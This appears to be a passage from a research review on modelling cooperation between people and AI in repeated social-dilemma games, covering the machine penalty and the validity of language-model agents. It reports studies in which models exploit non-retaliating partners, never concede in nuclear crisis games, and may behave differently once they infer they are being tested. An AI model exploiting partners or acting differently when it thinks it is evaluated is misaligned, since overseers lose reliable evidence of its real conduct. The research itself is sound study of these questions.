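In new sessions of familiar games, the learning model did about as well as the best machine-learning method. It outperformed the machine-learning methods when the test data differed from the training data, although its lead over one of them in new kinds of game narrowly missed statistical significance. A simulation of people and AI will nearly always have to predict situations that differ from its data, so the second and third tests matter more for it than the first.

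Versions of the model predicted significantly worse when players learned to choose among fixed strategies, such as tit for tat or always defect. Many of the simulations described earlier represent people in roughly this way. But letting players learn at every point in a match, or dividing them into two types, made almost no difference to the prediction errors. Models with different mechanisms can therefore pass the same test, so identifying the right mechanism requires other evidence.

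Accurate average predictions leave a lot of uncertainty about any one group. For a game with Δ = 0.11, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 people for 10,000 matches each. The middle 90 per cent of groups ended with cooperation rates from 0 to 79 per cent, although all the simulated players followed the same learning rule. No experiment has run long enough to check this, as people played between 6 and 65 matches in most real sessions.

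### Using learning algorithms to represent people

A modeller could also skip the fitting and represent people as Q-learners, the reward-driven learners described earlier. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) compared the cooperation rates of Q-learners with those of people in laboratory experiments under similar conditions and found correlations consistently above 0.8.

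*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that people cooperated more than Q-learners in all 12 versions of the game it tested, and significantly more in eight. The versions combined three rewards for mutual cooperation with four values of δ. The correlation can be high even when people cooperate more, because it shows only whether the two sets of rates rise and fall together. If people cooperated at rates of 20, 50 and 80 per cent in three games and Q-learners at 0, 30 and 60 per cent, the correlation would be perfect and every prediction would be 20 points too low.

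People and algorithms also differed in their strategies. Both played tit for tat, but algorithms that always faced the same partner hardly ever used grim trigger, which is common among people. Some of these algorithms instead learned to cooperate only after mutual defection. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and would average 2 points a round in the example game.

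These results depended on how the researchers set up the algorithms. When the algorithms changed partners within larger groups, grim trigger became common and the alternating strategy disappeared. When the algorithms experimented more, they cooperated more than people did in games where both δ and the reward for cooperation were very high. Q-learners can therefore suggest in which games people will cooperate more, but they are a poor guide to how much people will cooperate or how people will respond to defection.

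### How people play with AI partners

All the human data so far come from people playing other people, and people may treat an AI differently. Researchers call the tendency to cooperate less with machines the machine penalty. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

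In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either a person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found no such difference in cooperation in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. But in games with a fixed number of rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with an artificial agent than with another person, even though the agent acted on behalf of a human.

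Communication can remove the gap, but the AI's behaviour also matters. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people exchanged messages and then played a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round. They knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI partners were language models with one of three personas.

| AI persona | How it behaved | Human cooperation compared with human partners |
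|---|---|---|
| Fair, with a slight preference for its own interest | Mostly cooperated, sometimes broke promises | No significant difference |
| Cooperative | Nearly always cooperated and kept its promises | Lower, by about half a standard deviation |
| Selfish | Mostly defected and often broke promises | Lower, by about one standard deviation |

People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but this does not show that breaking promises increases cooperation, because the personas also wrote different messages and fair agents reached more agreements to cooperate. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the messages the same and randomly varying how often the agent breaks its promises.

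In this experiment, the cooperative agent could not retaliate against a person who exploited it, because the next round brought a new partner. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied AI partners that could retaliate. In that study, 180 people played GPT-5.2 and 54 played each other. Everyone played seven matches with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. The strategy columns in the table show estimated percentages of participants and leave out two less common strategies.

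| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49 per cent | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| AI, chat before each match | 84 per cent | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 |
| AI, chat before every round | 85 per cent | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Person, chat before every round | About 77 per cent | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 |

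With chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine matches out of ten and rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation for further conversation to repair. The strategy estimates suggest that people reciprocated with other people but cooperated unconditionally with the AI. That difference is less certain because, when people chatted with the AI before every round, only 16 per cent of rounds came after a defection and could help to tell these strategies apart.

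The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played it without chat and those who played each other were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, because the two laboratories used the same instructions and recruited similar students. But a difference between the laboratories would look the same in the data as an effect of chat or of the partner. Participants also had three times as long to chat with an AI as with a person, to allow for slow replies.

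No one in the experiment played another person without chat, so it can't show whether chat removed a machine penalty or there was none to remove. As a rough comparison, the learning model of Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicts that, with these payoffs, 48 per cent of people playing another person would cooperate in the first round of their first match. People playing the AI without chat cooperated in the first round 50 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the match. The penalty may therefore have been small in this game even without chat, but the model's typical error is 12 points, so a penalty can't be ruled out.

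Anwar and Georgalos report that participants carried out only about half of their threats to punish. This result would be easy to misuse in a simulation because it combines messages from people and from the AI. By the paper's message counts, people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in the treatment with chat before every round, so the result mostly describes GPT-5.2.

### Separating the label from the behaviour

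How people treat an AI partner may depend on knowing that it is an AI or on what it does. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the partner's label. Thirty people played the example game for 50 rounds each with what they believed to be a person, a rule-based program and a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo always chose the partner's moves. The label significantly affected most measures of cooperation, though the size of the effects is uncertain with so few participants. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), an experiment with 402 people, found that the gender assigned to an AI can also affect cooperation.

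A partner's behaviour can affect cooperation more than whether it is labelled a person or an AI. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 per cent of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and cooperated when their partner did the same, whether that partner was a person or an AI.

People also respond to what an AI seems designed to do. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play repeated games against algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms. A simulation with a single "AI" label would not capture this difference, so human behaviour in the model should depend on both the type of AI and the AI's record, with a separate parameter for each.

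### Distrust and willingness to exploit

People may defect on an AI because they expect it to defect, or because they don't mind taking advantage of it. Suppose a person in a single round of the example game thinks the AI will cooperate with probability q, and feels guilt worth G points if they defect on a cooperator. Cooperating is worth 3q to this person and defecting is worth (5−G)q + (1−q). Cooperation is at least as good if

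G ≥ 1 + 1/q.

Either a lower q or a lower G can turn a cooperator into a defector, but the two call for different remedies. The last column shows what happens if people receive convincing proof that their partner will cooperate.

| Person | q | G | G needed to cooperate | Move | Move after proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays another person | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Distrusts the AI | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.67 | Defect | Cooperate |
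| Is willing to exploit the AI | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Defect | Defect |

A model with one parameter for "attitude to AI" could match an experiment's cooperation rate and still wrongly predict whether making AI systems more trustworthy would help. Data on moves alone can't separate the two motives. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partner to do, and counted defection as exploitation when the participant had expected cooperation. Participants who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a person. Together with the results of Karpus and colleagues, this suggests that a lower G explains at least part of the machine penalty.

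Distrust seems to matter more in an experiment reported in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026). Participants played a public goods game with other people and could not use AI themselves. When they knew that others in their group might consult an AI, they contributed less and expected smaller contributions from the others. There was little change in the share of people who cooperate only if others do. A model could reproduce this pattern by keeping people's strategies fixed and lowering their expectations. But participants also saw possible AI users as socially more distant, which might make participants more willing to exploit them too.

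The learning rule shows how these motives could develop over time. If distrust lowers the chance of opening with cooperation at δ = 0.9 from 53 to 40 per cent, one ten-round match of mutual cooperation raises it to 80 per cent. The same match raises the chance to 87 per cent for someone who started without distrust, so the gap shrinks from 13 to 7 percentage points.

People can instead exploit AI more as they gain experience. In the fitted model, a person who opens with defection against an AI that always cooperates keeps defecting for about three rounds on average. Over a ten-round match, this person earns a V of about 12.8, and the chance that they open the next match with cooperation drops to about 10 per cent. If the AI had responded to the first defection by defecting for the rest of the match, the chance would have been 44 per cent. These figures assume that people learn from AI partners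 in the same way as from human partners, which a researcher could test by fitting λ separately for each type of partner.

### Which parts of a model these data can test

Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's study earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up. GPT-5.2 could gain only points in a game by defecting. It could not keep the money, resist a shutdown or become less dependent on people. Results from students playing such a system for small sums therefore cannot validate a model in which a powerful AI stands to gain a great deal from defecting. Raising the stakes for the participants would not solve this, because the AI would still have only points to gain.

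| Part of the model | What experiments like these can test | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Human strategies | How people open and respond with each type of partner | How people would act if the AI could seriously harm them |
| Human expectations | Whether people expect an AI to cooperate, and how quickly its record changes their minds | What they would expect from a far more capable AI |
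| Human learning | Changes over several matches | Changes over years |
| Retaliation by people | Whether people punish an AI when it lowers their own payoff slightly | Whether they would shut down a system they depend on |
| Institutions | Whether chat, fines or contracts change how people treat an AI | Whether anyone could enforce the rules against a powerful AI |
| The AI's payoffs | Nothing | What the AI would gain from defecting and lose in a conflict |

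Even for the parts that experiments can test, the results may not carry over to the next AI system. A modeller could check this by fitting the human parameters to experiments with one language model and predicting how people will play with a newer one. If the predictions fail even though the new system plays like the old one, people are responding to something the simulation leaves out, such as the system's reputation.

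## Language models as simulated players

A large language model (LLM) can play thousands of games for less than it costs to recruit a few hundred people, so researchers increasingly use LLM agents to stand in for human players. They also use these agents to represent AI systems, and the two uses need different evidence to justify them.

An LLM agent that plays an AI directly shows how that model behaves under that prompt. If GPT-5.2 defects in the last round of a game, that is evidence about GPT-5.2, though the result may not extend to other prompts, models or situations. When an LLM agent stands in for a human, its moves are evidence about people only if someone has shown that they match what people do. CoopEval didn't need that comparison because its models played AIs. It is needed in a hybrid simulation that uses one model to play both the human and the AI, where a cooperation rate of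 90 per cent might show only that the model cooperates with itself.

### How well simulated people match real ones

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares twelve models with published results from experiments on people. All twelve are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The first of the benchmark's five environments is the example game.

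| Environment | Human result | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Example game, ten rounds | Cooperation of 20 to 50 per cent across studies, falling over time | None of 12 in this range. Ten cooperated at least 73 per cent of the time and two at most 7 per cent |
| Public goods game, groups of four, ten rounds | Contributions start near 50 per cent of the endowment and fall to about 15 per cent | 8 of 11 matched the start and none matched the end |
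| Bargaining, including ultimatum and dictator games | Average ultimatum offer of 40 per cent, average dictator gift of 28 per cent | 1 of 12 matched the offer and none matched the gift |
| Request game | 17 is the most common request | The closest match was the largest model, Qwen3-32B |
| Naming game, 24 players | Players always settle on one name, and a determined minority of 21 to 25 per cent can change it | 10 of 12 settled on a name. The minority needed was outside the human range in all seven models where it could be estimated |

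In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other. In the request game, each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives that amount, plus a 20-point bonus if they ask for exactly one point less than the other player.

The models matched human play best at the start of the public goods game, but seven of the eleven then contributed more as the game went on, and only one contributed less. Two much simpler programs matched people better. Contributions from a rule that gives more when others do fell from 48 to 7 per cent of the endowment, much as people's do, and a basic reinforcement learner cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds of the example game. Where human data exist, a fitted learning rule is therefore a safer choice for simulating the human players than any of these twelve models.

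The models also poorly predicted how people respond to institutions such as fines. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, contributions rose when players could pay to punish one another. Nine models allowed the same comparison, and in four of them punishment had the opposite effect, significantly lowering final contributions by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

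Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. A match on average contributions can hide free-riders, because a group where half the players give everything and the rest give nothing has the same average as one where everyone gives half. The human range for the example game also combines studies with different designs, so a stricter test would use people who had played the same ten rounds for the same payoffs. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that most of the human participants were students in Western countries and that the results do not show how frontier models behave.

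### Believable is not the same as valid

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed studies that simulated societies with LLM agents. They found that many relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable, and that even the most rigorous did not adequately show that a model's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose.

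One review sorts validation methods by whether they use outside evidence and whether they rely on judgement. Asking people whether a simulated conversation looks human uses outside evidence but relies on their judgement. Sensitivity analysis doesn't rely on judgement, but it compares the model only with itself. A statistical comparison with human data uses outside evidence without relying on judgement. Claims about how people would behave need this kind of evidence, because two agents can hold a believable conversation about trust and still cooperate twice as often as people would.

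Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. The pairwise copying rule may misrepresent people, but a modeller can see the rule and vary β. Nobody can trace a language model's move through its billions of parameters in the same way. The models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes when playing members of social groups, and an agent may refer to past events that never happened in the simulation.

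### Language models playing as themselves

When an LLM agent represents an AI, its differences from people are part of the result. An early example comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), which used models that are now several generations old. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the game.

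GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it also earned more points. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 scored 90, whereas cooperating throughout would have scored 72. Because the program never retaliated, the experiment could not distinguish an unforgiving player from one that exploits a harmless partner. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in every round, which suggests exploitation. It began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

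de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older models with newer ones that reason at length before answering. The models played 20 rounds with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 against scripted partners. A generous partner rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just often enough to encourage cooperation, while making sure it never earned less than the model. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and the facial expression shown after each round.

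| | Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with a generous partner | 74 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Cooperation with an extortionate partner | 20 to 28 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Good reputation and bad reputation | 59 and 33 per cent | 62 and 42 per cent |
| Cooperative and competitive expressions | 55 and 44 per cent | No significant difference overall |
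| Cooperation when cooperating is always the better move | About 60 per cent | 100 per cent |

The paper's figure for the older models with an extortionate partner, 33.4 per cent, is the same as its figure for a bad reputation. This is probably a copying error, since the other averages imply a value between 20 and 28 per cent. All the averages for the older models, except the one in the last row, come from an analysis that also included human players, so the comparison between model generations is approximate.

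The newer models' choices depended more on their partner's actions and less on its expression. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training, and only the newer models had to explain every move in the main experiments. De Melo and colleagues suggest isolating the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in a single model.

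The newer models differed most in the last round with a generous partner. Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expression. This difference would not appear in a simulation whose games never have a known last round.

### An exit that nobody used

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the options involved conceding something or withdrawing, and no model chose any of them in 21 games and about 650 choices. The most accommodating option the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

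The rules gave the models little reason to withdraw. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Several prompts also warned against backing down. In one scenario, allies would defect if the player appeared weak, and another included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Withdrawing therefore had a very low payoff (the outside payoff in the earlier discussion of exit), so staying may have been the better choice. Payne suggests that training may make concessions unusually hard for models, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the scoring and the prompts. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

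The result still shows that players might not use an exit. To find out whether a model is reluctant to leave, a researcher could have it play the example game with a partner who always defects. Staying would earn the model at most 1 point a round, while leaving would earn it 2.5 points a round in some runs and 0.5 in others. A model that responds to payoffs would leave in the first case and stay in the second. If the tested model stayed in both, the option to leave would not protect it from a bad partner, regardless of what models with programmed leaving rules predict.

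### Games the model has already read about

The example game is convenient for readers but a poor test for a language model. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is so widely discussed that a model may repeat what it has read instead of responding to the situation. Bin Tareaf's check is to run four versions of each game. For the example game, they could look like this:

| Version | What the model reads | T, R, P, S | Best move in a single round |
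|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two players cooperate or defect | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect |
| Renamed | Two laboratories share or withhold data | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect |
| Renamed, with new numbers | Two farms open or close a canal | 52, 32, 12, 2 | Defect |
| Changed payoffs | Two players cooperate or defect | 2, 3, 1, 1.5 | Cooperate |

Renaming shows whether a model is reacting to familiar words or numbers. Only the last version changes the best move, so it is the clearest test of whether the model follows the payoffs. It still reveals little about a model that cooperates almost every time in the original game, because that model could choose the best move in the changed game out of habit. The test was more informative for the newer models in de Melo and colleagues' study, which cooperated with extortionate partners only 18 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but always did so once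 cooperation was the better move.

Several models in the benchmark failed such tests. In a version of the repeated game where cooperation was best in every round, Qwen3-32B cooperated through round nine and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of a prisoner's dilemma, but here defecting gained nothing. In a changed ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, and so should have rejected anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill, used that threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the point where people usually start rejecting in the ordinary game.

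In the benchmark, whether a model said it recognised the game did not predict how it played, so asking is not a substitute for changing the payoffs.

### Wording, labels and the order of options

Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation more than the institution under study. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two moves, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. But presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the agent a selfish personality, had one in 56 of 111. Telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step, which a researcher might consider a neutral instruction, lowered cooperation by 99 points.

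Crisis games show the same sensitivity. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt framed the situation in terms of coercion, and the overall escalation rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

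Researchers can check whether a result depends on wording by writing several prompts and running every institution under each of them. Suppose a fine raises cooperation by 20 points on average, but its effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 30 points. A study with one wording then has a standard error of at least 30 points, even with a million runs. Nine independently written prompts reduce it to about 10 points, and 36 reduce it to 5. The prompts should vary the order of the moves, their names and the unit of payoff. Akata and colleagues used points, dollars and coins, with different letters for the moves, to test GPT-4's failure to return to cooperation after a defection. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two combinations, both using coins.

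Researchers can also test whether a result depends on a word or on the rule behind it. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built small societies of six agents that earned energy by solving cybersecurity problems and dropped out when their energy ran out. The agents elected one agent to assign the work. When Zhang and Shang replaced political words such as "election" with neutral symbols, agents still competed for the position, so the competition didn't depend on those words.

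### Models that recognise a test

Even if a model has never seen a particular game, it may infer that it is in an experiment and that nothing real depends on its answer. It might then cooperate because it expects an evaluator to approve, or take risks it would avoid in real work. In either case, the game would poorly predict how the model behaves as someone's purchasing agent.

Models can also refuse to choose a move when asked directly. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike. Its experiment therefore uses two fictional countries with a fixed history of events, and asks for a level of pressure from 0 to 10. The models answer this version, but their answers may not carry over to real countries. Researchers should report refusals separately, because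 counting them as cooperation would make a model look more peaceful than the data justify.

Researchers can check a result by hiding the game inside an ordinary task, such as two agents sharing a computing budget, and comparing the moves with those in the plain version. In a separate session, they can ask the model whether the text looks like a test. They can also vary what the moves affect. In four of Zhang and Shang's societies, the energy balance remained visible, but running out had no effect. Agents in these societies made 1 transfer to each other, compared with 41 in the matched societies, although they still competed for the right to assign work. Points that affect nothing may therefore be a poor substitute for resources an agent needs, even when the prompt describes both in the same way.

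### Models that change or disappear

If the players use a model on a company's servers, the program and the random seed are not enough to repeat a run exactly, because the company may update or withdraw the model. Payne identified one of the three models by a dated version, another only as "gpt-5.2" and the third as a preview release, so it may soon be impossible to repeat those runs exactly.

A new version of a model can play quite differently from the previous one. In the benchmark, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds of the example game and Qwen2.5-7B in 100 per cent, although both come from the same laboratory and are about the same size. Researchers should therefore report the model version and the dates of the runs with their results.

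A researcher who uses a downloaded model can keep the exact files and repeat the experiment later. Bin Tareaf chose downloaded models for this reason and accepted that the results would not cover the strongest systems. With a hosted model, the researcher can save every prompt and reply, and alternate runs with and without the institution so that an update affects both equally. The researcher can also repeat a fixed set of games every week to detect changes in the model. If cooperation in a set of 100 games drops from 80 to 65 per cent, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, and the researcher should check whether the model has changed before pooling runs from before and after the drop.

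### A hundred copies are not a hundred players

A simulation with 100 agents running on one model looks like a sample of 100 players, but the copies share the same training and tend to make the same choices. If the correlation between their choices is ρ, then n copies carry about as much information about language models in general as

n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent players. At ρ = 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine. At ρ = 0.5, they are worth about two.

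The setup of a naming game can produce agreement that looks like a convention forming without negotiation. In five models, the agents agreed on a name from the first interaction, always choosing the first one on the list. Every agent had seen the list in the same order, and the program substituted the first name whenever it could not read a reply. After Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent and removed that substitution, the same models needed 75 to 129 interactions to settle on a name. They still converged on the same name, which suggests a preference built into the model.

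Even different models stop being independent once they interact, so Zhang and Shang treated each society as a single observation, just as a run would be. Their main comparison used more than 18,000 model calls but only 12 societies, half using GPT and half using DeepSeek. Giving the elected agent real control over the work increased inequality in both model families, which is better evidence than the same result from more agents in one family would have been.

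Whether similarity between copies of a language model is a flaw depends on whom the copies represent. A hundred copies of one model represent a hundred people poorly, because people would disagree more, and giving each copy a different name or biography may not fix that. But if the simulation represents one company running a hundred copies of its system, the researcher should keep the copies identical, because the real ones would be similar too. The researcher should then repeat the whole simulation with other model families and report each family's results separately.
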